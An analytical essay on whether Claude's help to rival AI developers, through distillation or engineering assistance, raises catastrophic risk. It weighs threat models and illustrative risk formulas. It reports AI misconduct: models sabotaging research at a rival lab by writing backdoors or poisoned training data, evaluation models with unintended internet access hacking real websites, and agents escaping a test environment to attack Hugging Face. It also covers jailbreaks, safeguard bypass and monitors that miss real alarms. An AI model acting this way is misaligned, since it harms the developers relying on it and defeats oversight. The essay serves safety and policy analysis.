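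According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios said that distilled models lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less. That is mainly a commercial complaint. It becomes a safety concern only if the weaker copy is still capable enough to be dangerous.

### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

In February Anthropic said that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development.

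Part of the agencies' account cannot be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have confused dates or versions of V3. The mistake doesn't mean that DeepSeek distilled nothing, but it makes the rest of the list harder to trust.

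There is a similar dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but remained behind Fable 5. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) objected that there was no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

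K3's tendency to call itself Claude is some evidence that it was trained on Claude's text. It doesn't show how much that text improved K3, or that the text came from Fable. Lambert thinks training on Fable's answers probably had no effect on K3, because Anthropic had released Fable only the month before. The agencies nevertheless say that Moonshot took significant amounts of Fable data for K3. Anthropic's September account doesn't support their claim, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at Opus and mentions only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu.

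Lambert's doubts go beyond K3. When Anthropic made its first accusations, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he didn't think it was crucial to the companies' abilities or that anyone could easily measure how much it narrowed their gap with the American models. In his later note, he argues that distillation is losing importance as more of a model's final performance comes from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by another sceptic, accepts that a frontier model's text gives reasoning training a very good start but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress.

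One of Lambert's doubts has weakened since February. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but Anthropic has since reported about 80 times as many in two weeks. Alibaba's total is larger still. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, it would be about 151 billion tokens, more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. Alibaba presumably collected so much because it thought the text was useful, though it may have kept only a small part for training.

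The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation lets Chinese developers improve faster and further than they could alone, and that others can then distil the improved model. If so, counting each company's own requests to Claude would understate the benefit. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues instead that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies, because large technology firms have plenty of their own data.

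The evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but Premise 1 requires only that it speed up development materially. It probably does when a company enters a field where it has few good examples and a supplier's model is well ahead. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

### Whether the teacher's safeguards carry over

Anthropic protects Claude partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that flag requests in a restricted category. A student model trained on Claude's answers doesn't acquire the classifiers, because they aren't part of the model that writes the answers. It can learn to refuse, but only if its developer leaves refusals in the training data. The physics team in the earlier example would discard them without meaning any harm, because a refusal never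 matches the known answer.

In September Anthropic said that its safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models. This is true of the classifiers, but whether refusals transfer depends on what the receiving developer keeps and what safety training it adds. Kratsios instead claimed in his memo that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security protocols. A developer can also lose them through neglect, which would be just as dangerous.

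A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In a 2025 experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, through data that looks harmless. But the effect appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same pretrained model, so a model that a rival pretrained itself probably wouldn't pick up Claude's caution this way.

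Tests of finished models have found some weak safeguards. In April 2026 researchers compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that K2.5 had similar abilities to the other two in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Some of the researchers came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

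Zhipu's GLM-5.3 may be a more worrying case. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing it. A US government testing centre later rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Zhipu had also tried to distil these skills from Fable, but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results. A teacher model's safeguards can therefore limit what a student model learns, even if the student doesn't inherit them, because the student can't learn from answers the teacher withholds.

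None of these tests shows that distillation caused the weak safeguards. Moonshot and Zhipu chose how much safety training to give their models, and they might have chosen the same amount if they had never used Claude. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model with and without Claude's answers, give both versions the same safety training, and compare how often they refuse. Premise 2 doesn't depend on the result, because it would be just as true of a company that neglected safety for other reasons.

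## Which threat models would support the concern

Premise 2 is that some receiving developers would build models capable of catastrophe without safeguards to match. Anthropic described its version of this concern in Section 6.1 of its February 2026 risk report, which lists distillation, the spread of Anthropic's methods and the growth of the industry as ways the company may speed up other developers. Of these, only distillation involves work by Claude.

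Anthropic calls these channels "meaningful caveats" to the low risk ratings in the rest of the report. Those ratings cover harm that Anthropic's own models might do. They don't cover a rival's model that Claude helped build, so readers can't infer anything about that model from a "very low" rating for Claude.

Section 6.1 doesn't amount to a threat model, because Anthropic doesn't identify the other developers and describes the danger only as "similar risks to the ones ours pose". Anthropic explains those risks elsewhere in the report. People might use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons, or new and worse ones. A *misaligned* model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage important work. Automated research might move too fast for anyone to manage.

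Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company's classifiers avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms", meaning the ban on using Claude to build competing models. A company that violates those terms may also be careless about safety, but it may just want a better product.

The table turns these worries into four threat models for receiving developers.

| Threat model | Actor and resources | Capability reached | Harm | Evidence that would confirm it |
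|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless release | A company with enough chips to train a capable model and little interest in safety work | Helping people with basic technical training to make a known weapon or break into computers | A small group kills many people or cripples vital services | Novices do much better at laboratory work with the released model than with a search engine |
| Decisive power | A state or very large company with a great many chips | Research fast enough to turn a lead in AI into a lead in weapons and surveillance | One group gains lasting control over others | The developer improves much faster than its chips can explain |
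| Unsupervised research | A well-equipped company that lets AI do most of its research | Tripling the pace at which training methods improve | Dangerous abilities appear before anyone tests for them, or people lose control | The computing needed for a given ability falls abnormally fast |
| Corrupted development | A developer, careful or not, that relies on another company's misaligned model | Critical research and coding with little human checking | The new model has hidden flaws or harmful aims | Investigators trace a security hole or tampered training data to the helping model |

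### The risk as a product

Anthropic sometimes estimates a threat's *expected damages* by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. In August 2026, it broke misalignment risk down further, into the probability that a problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents, according to thezvi's newsletter commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts.

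Nobody can measure them for receiving developers either. Writing them out is still useful, because it shows which part a sceptic should attack. Suppose that a developer would build a dangerous model sooner or later even without help, so that help only brings the date forward. Then

added risk = *r* × *u* × *h* × *t*

where *r* is the probability that the developer reaches the dangerous capability, *u* is the probability that its model then lacks commensurate safeguards, *h* is the yearly chance that such a model leads to catastrophe, and *t* is the number of years by which help brings it forward. The formula assumes that defences, such as vaccines or better computer security, catch up on the same date either way. It also leaves out any protection that faster AI development might bring, which is the subject of premise 3.

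Suppose *r* is 80%, *u* is 90% and *h* is 0.5%, and the help saves four months. The added risk is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.005 × 1/3, or 0.12%. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that is 12,000 expected deaths, so a small probability isn't enough to dismiss the concern. But if another company publishes an equally capable and equally unprotected model one month after the helped model appears, only that month counts, and the added risk falls to 0.03%.

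This version of the formula suits a careless release best. The other threat models need different factors.

### Careless release

Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions. Anthropic already treats it as able to significantly help people with a basic science background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it says this is hard to judge with full confidence. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of a higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team needs to develop a new weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

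The trials behind these judgements tested planning. In one, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Participants thought the model had compensated for expertise they lacked, and their plans looked plausible on paper. But the model made arithmetic errors and couldn't overcome the physical and scaling problems of turning a plan into a working weapon. The trial also had only ten participants. The evidence therefore supports the model's usefulness for planning much better than it supports any estimate of *h*, the chance that someone causes a catastrophe with it.

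Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, makes the case for worrying anyway in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025). He points out that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. He thinks the leading companies have few technical secrets left, so others will soon match any dangerous ability that one of them reaches. That makes *r* high but *t* small, because a supplier's help can't bring the danger forward by much if developers can catch up within months by themselves.

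Adler also concedes the main doubts about *h*, which are that few people want to attack others with a biological weapon and that those who do may find laboratory materials harder to get than advice. This doesn't reassure him, because all of those people could use a freely downloadable model. The yearly chance is still the weakest factor in this threat model, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.01% rather than 0.5% would get a final answer fifty times smaller.

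The capability is easier to demonstrate for hacking. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model turned more than half of them into attacks that could run arbitrary code. With Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anyone who downloaded a model with the same ability could run it without those classifiers.

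It's less clear that hacking alone would cause a catastrophe large enough to support this argument. Anthropic leaves hacking out of the core threat models in its risk reports. thezvi finds this odd, though he understands the reasoning that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough by itself.

### How much developers' safeguards differ

Anthropic's list of protections is a useful standard for *u*. For a model that could help someone make a known biological weapon, the company considers these protections proportionate to the risk: classifiers that check requests as they arrive, vetting for users who want exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, intelligence about attackers, a quick response to new *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and security against theft of the model's weights.

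A company that publishes its weights can't rely on most of this list. Anyone can download the model and remove the classifiers, and the company can't fix a jailbreak in copies already downloaded. It can still train the model to refuse, or remove dangerous material from the training data. Anthropic removed some material from the data for Claude Opus 4.6, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this with further training. So by Anthropic's standard, *u* is close to 1 for an open-weight model capable enough to help with such a weapon, even if the developer is conscientious.

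The evidence about particular companies is weaker than this general point. When DeepSeek released its rival to o1 in early 2025, Anthropic tested the model and called it the most concerning it had examined, because the model had few if any guardrails on sensitive biological questions. The model was not yet very capable in biology, and Adler notes that Anthropic had an incentive to criticise it. Anthropic or researchers with ties to it also helped produce the later findings of weak safeguards in Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3, while a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The independent evidence that these models are capable is therefore stronger than the independent evidence that their developers are careless.

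American companies don't all meet the same standard either. Adler wrote in May 2025 that some had failed to run the rigorous tests they had promised governments and the public. He also criticised Anthropic, which appeared to have loosened its security commitments just in time for the release of Claude Opus 4 to comply with them.

Anthropic acknowledged limits to its own protections too, writing in June 2026 that a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. No developer, including the supplier, would qualify if "commensurate" protections had to stop every attacker. The word has to mean something like "about as good as the supplier's own protections", and by that measure the clearest gap is between companies that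 publish their weights and those that don't.

### Decisive power

In August Anthropic described how an authoritarian regime could build a "self-reinforcing lead" in AI over the rest of the world. The lead could grow into a major advantage in science and technology, and then lead to sudden advances in warfare and the surveillance of citizens. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, applies a similar worry to companies. A company could build AI safely and still gain illegitimate power if it tightly controlled an AI workforce that could outthink millions of top human experts.

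Refusals and classifiers offer little protection when the developer is the danger, because the developer can switch them off. Safeguards that match this risk would have to limit the developer. Forethought suggests that a responsible outside body should approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, and that the company's governance should let it put the public interest ahead of its shareholders' interests.

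Speed matters differently in this threat model as well. Arriving four months earlier is worth little to a developer that still comes second. The added risk is closer to

added risk = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *k* × *a*

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the developer's chances of gaining a decisive lead with and without the help, *k* is the chance that the lead turns into lasting power, and *a* is the chance that the developer abuses it. If help raises the chance of a lead from 5% to 6%, *k* is 30% and *a* is 50%, the added risk is 0.15%.

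The change from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is the weakest factor. A developer that needs a supplier's model to catch up is behind that supplier to begin with. The supplier can also use better tools than it sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, which it doesn't plan to release. A receiving developer with Fable would be racing a supplier with something stronger. Help of this kind can narrow a gap, but it would rarely put the follower in front. (The supplier might then gain decisive power itself, which is a reason to worry about the supplier.)

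However, a state could do great harm at home without leading the world in AI. To watch its citizens, it only needs a model that is good enough and cheap enough to run. The help would matter more in that case, but engineers building a surveillance system can probably use an existing open-weight model instead of training a frontier one.

Outsiders might also struggle to see a decisive lead forming. Forethought observes that a company can currently rule out extremely rapid progress by a rival because it knows roughly how many chips the rival has. If most gains came from better software, chip counts would no longer rule this out, and companies might cut corners for fear of falling behind a rival whose progress they could no longer judge.

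### Unsupervised research

Forethought treats an AI model as very dangerous if it could speed up AI research enough to triple the pace at which a company's software improves, compared with 2020–2023. For example, if the computing needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every year, tripling the pace would make it halve every four months, an eightfold fall in one year. Forethought chose yearly halving as an illustration and did not measure it.

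The author thinks this would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks. By Amdahl's law, a model that did 75% of the work would have to do it nine times as fast to triple the team's overall speed, even if the team never had to wait for chips.

Forethought wants companies to act earlier, once they have made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. Assuming the same yearly halving, that is an eightfold fall in 18 months. Forethought says a company should then pause unless it has adequate protections, such as security that can keep out a state and monitoring that can stop a misaligned model from tampering with its successors.

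In August, Anthropic described a far more extreme transition, in which a year's progress equals a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold increase in effective computing. It regards a doubled pace of progress as only an early warning. Axios reports that the company sees signs of acceleration in automated research, but the company thinks the pace hasn't doubled.

Current models fall short of running this research alone. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic tests whether a model can find the causes of hard problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on this test and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

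If a supplier builds a model that can triple the speed of research, it will probably use the model on its own research before selling access, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. The supplier would then face the danger before any customer did. So the weakest factor is the chance that a customer starts such a process with a rented model when the supplier hasn't already started one. That could still happen if the customer has many more chips than the supplier or uses the model more recklessly.

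The evidence for poor supervision is better, and it comes from the leading companies. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. If one of the best-equipped developers missed this, one that is rushing to catch up might miss more. But this also means a developer's reputation for care is weak evidence that it can supervise automated research.

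### Corrupted development

The threat models so far all assume that the supplier's model does what the receiving developer asks. In "Pathway 7" of its February risk report, Anthropic considers a Claude model that sabotages research at another company with the resources to train frontier systems. Anthropic expected some frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, so this threat model covers customers who use Claude for engineering, whom Section 6.1 leaves out.

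A misaligned helper might do deliberately poor work on safety research, or write a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness in the code that a later model could exploit. If it produces training data, it could slip in examples that give the new model harmful aims. It would need enough of these examples to change the new model, while keeping each one subtle and the total small enough that nobody investigates. Anthropic expects that data too subtle to detect would have little effect, because ordinary training on clean data would tend to overwhelm it.

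Anthropic rates how strongly three things reduce the Pathway 7 risk. Two of its ratings changed between the February report and the June system card.

| What reduces the risk | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is unlikely to attempt sabotage | Moderate | Moderate |
| Few frontier developers use Claude for this work | Weak | Moderate |
| The user would probably notice | Moderate | Weak |

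Anthropic improved its rating for limited use partly because of the new restriction, which it says gives rivals less incentive to use Fable 5 for significant AI research. The restriction therefore protects against sabotage as well as unwanted acceleration of AI research. Anthropic lowered its rating for detection but still described it as fairly likely.

The added risk under this threat model is the probability that the helper has a tendency to sabotage, times the probability that it does critical work, times the probability that nobody catches it, times the resulting increase in the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic gives a 50% proportional increase as an example of the damage that concerns it. If a receiving developer's model already carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, sabotage on that scale would add one percentage point. With a 2% chance of a tendency to sabotage, a 30% chance of critical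 work and a 50% chance of escaping notice, the added risk is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. These probabilities are again only illustrative.

The tendency to sabotage is the weakest factor. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 has consistent harmful goals. But when outside testers wrote the opening steps of an attempt to sabotage research and let the model carry on, Mythos 5 continued more often than earlier models had. Anthropic doesn't consider this actively dangerous, since the testers had started the sabotage. Its models also tend to express a better opinion of Anthropic than of rival companies, though Anthropic doesn't consider the difference large enough to count as a tendency to sabotage them. The company's evidence that Claude would behave the same when working for a rival consists of "a few very lightweight assessments".

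Detecting misbehaviour is difficult even for Anthropic. By August it had an automated system that searched records of its models' internal work for signs of it, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two instances it threw out most of the genuine alarms too. A receiving developer would have to build a similar system while knowing less about Claude than Anthropic does.

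This threat model is broader than the others in one respect, because even a company with good intentions, strong safeguards and no plans to publish its weights could build a corrupted model. If many companies used the same helper, their models could all end up with the same flaw. But the obvious remedies are to fix the helper and check its work. Without evidence that Claude is misaligned, Pathway 7 adds little to the case for restricting Claude's help.

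### Three receiving developers

Consider a university group with 100 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the Olmo 3 team managed to use about 41% of that, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the group gets

100 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the group would need about 400 years to complete one. If Claude wrote perfect software that used the chips' full capacity, the group would still need about 160 years. Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, or roughly 1.4 million chip-hours at $2 each, so the group would need about 19 months just to reproduce that model.

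Better training methods help much more. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, the group can wait until it can finish the whole training run within a year on its own chips.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait before starting | Time until the model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 400 years |
| 1.5 times | 14.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 2 times | 8.6 years | 9.6 years |
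| 2.5 times | 6.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 8 times | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the rates of 1.5 for small scale and 2.5 for frontier scale. The rate of 2 is Forethought's yearly halving, and 8 is Forethought's danger threshold. Even at the fastest rate, the group would need nearly four years to match today's frontier. Companies with more chips could use the same methods and would get there long before. The group would therefore add close to nothing to *t*, and it has no realistic route to decisive power or self-accelerating research.

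Instead of training from scratch, the group could fine-tune an open-weight model, which takes far less computing. A careless group might remove a model's refusals this way, or make it better at hacking, and then publish the result. Most of the danger would still come from the company that released the original weights, since many other people could do the same with or without Claude's help.

An open-weight company with thousands of chips fits the careless-release threat model much better. It can train a capable model, it may benefit from both engineering help and distillation, and it can't recall what it publishes. A company such as Zhipu or Moonshot may already have passed the level that worried Anthropic in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has wins over Opus 4.8, a much newer model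 than Opus 4, on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with pathogens, but the wins make *r* look high.

If *r* is high because several such companies are close together, *t* is low for any one of them. Help matters most for the company that would be first to publish a new dangerous ability, and only until the next company publishes it. If open-weight models already have the ability, speeding up another model adds risk only if it is more dangerous than those already available. Each year without a catastrophe would also be some evidence against a high *h*, although one such year would hardly be enough to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 0.01% chance.

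A state-backed laboratory may be more careful than an open-weight company. It can keep its weights secret, screen its users and guard its buildings, so careless release is a less likely risk unless it chooses to publish. Decisive power is the more serious worry, and ordinary safety tests would reveal little about it because it depends on the state's intentions. The laboratory also needs a supplier's help the least. It can hire engineers or use domestic models, and if Anthropic is right about its own security, it might be able to steal the weights of a better model. It also has some reason to avoid foreign help, since letting another country's model write its training code would expose the state to the kind of sabotage that Anthropic describes in Pathway 7.

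## Whether speeding up other developers makes the world less safe

Premise 3 is that speeding up receiving developers raises the total risk of catastrophe. This depends a good deal on how far the developer is from the frontier. If a supplier's model saves four months for a company at the frontier, the world gets a new level of AI capability four months early. If the company is a year behind, the capability it reaches has already existed for months, and the help only lets one more company reach it sooner.

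Moving the frontier forward gives everyone less time to prepare for an ability that nobody has yet. Letting a follower catch up shrinks the leading company's lead and means that a less careful company gets the ability sooner. A careless release can therefore come earlier even if the ability first appears no earlier.

Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, since a student model learns mainly what its teacher can already do. Engineering help can speed up a leader or a follower, but the developers who receive it are usually behind their supplier, so it probably helps them catch up more often than it extends a lead. Catching up can still advance the frontier indirectly, because a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

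### Spending a lead on safety

A company or country that is ahead can use some of its lead to make its models safer. In a 2025 interview in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined that the United States was two years ahead of China and suggested using perhaps six months of that lead to address the dangers of its own AI.

The real lead is probably shorter. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put it at six to nine months. Suppose the lead is nine months, meaning a follower without AI help would need that long to reach the leader's present level. The leader then stops improving its models for six months to work on safety. Without help, the follower is still three months behind when the pause ends. If help makes the follower 1.39 times as fast, as in the earlier worked case, it closes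 the gap in 9/1.39, or about 6.5 months. The leader's margin after the pause falls from three months to about two weeks.

| Follower's speed | Months to close the gap | Margin after a six-month pause | Longest pause that keeps three months in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 9.0 | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.25 times | 7.2 | 1.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.39 times | 6.5 | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
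| 1.5 times | 6.0 | none | 3.0 months |

The last column may show the loss more realistically. A leader that insists on keeping a three-month margin would pause for less time, so it would lose two and a half months of safety work if the follower sped up by a factor of 1.39.

But the figure of 1.39 is relative to having no AI at all. If the follower could get a speed-up of 1.25 from an open-weight model, the supplier's help takes only about three more weeks off the leader's margin. The harm also depends on whether the leader uses its lead for safety, because a leader that would never have paused loses no safety work when a follower catches up. There is some evidence that Anthropic does use its lead this way. Lambert notes that Fable 5 reached the public more than two months after the company had finished training it.

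The example also assumes that the follower makes progress independently of the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. These companies can distil American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The estimate is rough and based on scarce evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that distillation isn't crucial.

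If the estimate is about right, a pause by the leader would slow its followers too, because they would have no new models to learn from. They would gain less from distillation as they approached the leader's present level. But a customer that had caught up could still use the leader's existing model to help write training code, and could then overtake the leader. A leader that plans to pause therefore has more reason to worry about distillation while its rivals are far behind, and about engineering help once they are close.

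### Less time for research, safeguards and law

A footnote in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists three ways faster AI development may increase risk and three ways it may reduce it. The footnote is about acceleration in general, so we need to check whether each reason still applies when the help only lets a trailing developer catch up.

One worry is that faster development shortens the period when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet very dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) bases much of its case for slowing down on this worry. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach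 critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

If that period would otherwise last two years, a 1.39-fold speed-up at the frontier would cut it to about 17 months. Safety researchers can use the same models, and if their work sped up by the same factor, they would get as much done in the shorter time. But their work may speed up less, because it probably needs a lot of research judgement, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgement.

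A developer that catches up with the leader shortens this period only if it makes the leader hurry. It might help if it publishes a model that outside safety researchers can study.

Anthropic's next reason is that faster development leaves less time to practise with safeguards. Companies, including those behind the leaders, release a model, see how people get round its protections, and improve them for the next one. A developer that reaches a dangerous ability after two generations of models has had less practice than one that took four. It can make up for some of this by using the methods Anthropic publishes for preventing jailbreaks and the theft of weights. Anthropic hopes others will adopt these methods, but a developer in a hurry may not. ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable ones back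 for months.

The last worry is that lawmakers and the wider public need time to understand AI and adapt to it. This seems the most solid of the three, because legislators don't speed up to match when engineers work 1.39 times as fast. International agreements take longer still. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that countries took decades to build the trust and the means of verification that earlier arms-control treaties relied on.

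A follower's progress gives governments less time to pass laws mainly when the danger comes from wide access. A government may have years to regulate two or three companies, but only months before an equally capable model is free to download. Careless followers may also cause visible trouble sooner, which can prompt governments to act. But that is a poor reason to help them, because it relies on an accident being small and teaching the right lesson.

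### Democracies, training methods and spare hardware

The footnote's first reason in favour of speed is that it may preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. That supports speeding up only some developers in democracies. The lead depends on the best American model, so helping an American company well behind Anthropic leaves it unchanged, while helping a Chinese company narrows it. In a separate policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

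People also disagree about how much a lead in AI matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If he is right, there is less reason to speed up American developers, and also less harm in helping Chinese ones.

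Another possible benefit of speeding up developers is that they would build highly advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks tend not to involve the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. But methods change because researchers find better ones, and a model that speeds up research speeds up that search too. The argument is therefore stronger when the model makes known methods run faster than when it helps discover new ones.

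Events since February have also made today's methods look less reassuring. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei wrote that a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and he pointed to less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. On this account, building advanced AI soon is safer only if later methods would be worse.

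The remaining reason is that a crucial advance would have fewer chips to run on if it came earlier. If it comes late, developers may already have an enormous stock of chips to use it on, and capabilities could then jump very quickly. Goldstein reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. If capacity quadruples every year, developers who reach an ability four months earlier will have about 37% less hardware at that point.

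That is a sizeable difference, but it depends on the assumption that chip supply grows at the same rate whatever happens in AI. If commercial success increases that supply, as Anthropic believes, faster AI progress may produce some of the extra hardware it was supposed to avoid.

Anthropic leaves open whether the benefits of speeding up AI development outweigh the harms, but the harms seem to weigh more when the company being helped is behind the frontier. All three possible benefits depend on the frontier reaching advanced AI earlier or on democracies staying ahead there. Help that only lets another company catch up brings almost none of these benefits, yet it still leaves less time to practise with safeguards and make law. So for companies that are catching up, the footnote supports premise 3 more strongly than its balanced list of reasons suggests, unless having more capable developers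 is itself a protection.

### Whether many developers are safer than a few

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argues that AI will remain safe only if people outside the few leading companies understand and use it. Independent researchers can find faults that a company misses or would rather not publish, and can test whether its safety claims are true. He also doubts that one private company can keep control of a technology this powerful. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense persuaded him that the government will eventually want AI to be either open or under its own control, and he considers an open ecosystem far safer.

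An obvious objection is that every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that each capable developer has an independent 5% chance of carelessly releasing a model that leads to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 14% with three developers and about 34% with eight. For eight developers to be as safe as three, scrutiny would have to cut each one's chance to about 1.9%. The 5% figure is invented, but the example shows that scrutiny would have to reduce each developer's risk substantially to offset the risk from the additional developers. It would also have to influence the least careful developers, who may pay the least attention to criticism.

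Much of the scrutiny doesn't require another frontier model, either. Researchers can study a fully open model such as Olmo 3 from training data to final weights, and outside evaluators can test a frontier model if its developer gives them access. Lambert could fairly answer that such access depends on the developer's goodwill. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence under an agreement that let the company veto publication. A developer with its own capable model doesn't need permission. But if it relies on Claude to write its training code, it is less independent than it looks, because it would inherit any flaws it failed to catch and could lose access to Claude at any time.

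What outsiders build may matter more than how many of them there are. Forethought suggests limiting AI that can automate AI research while encouraging AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. It argues that some of these tools would be useful even in an adversary's hands, because both sides gain from a treaty that an AI helps them find. Speeding up a team that builds such a tool could make the world safer. It is much harder to defend, on these grounds, helping a company build another general-purpose frontier model whose weights it plans to publish.

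### The calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, many employees of the leading AI companies wanted at least the option of going slower. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked for preparations and did not ask anyone to change speed yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, although Gold (2026) reported the statement as a call to slow down now in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

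Not all the signatories expected pacing to work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considered it extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

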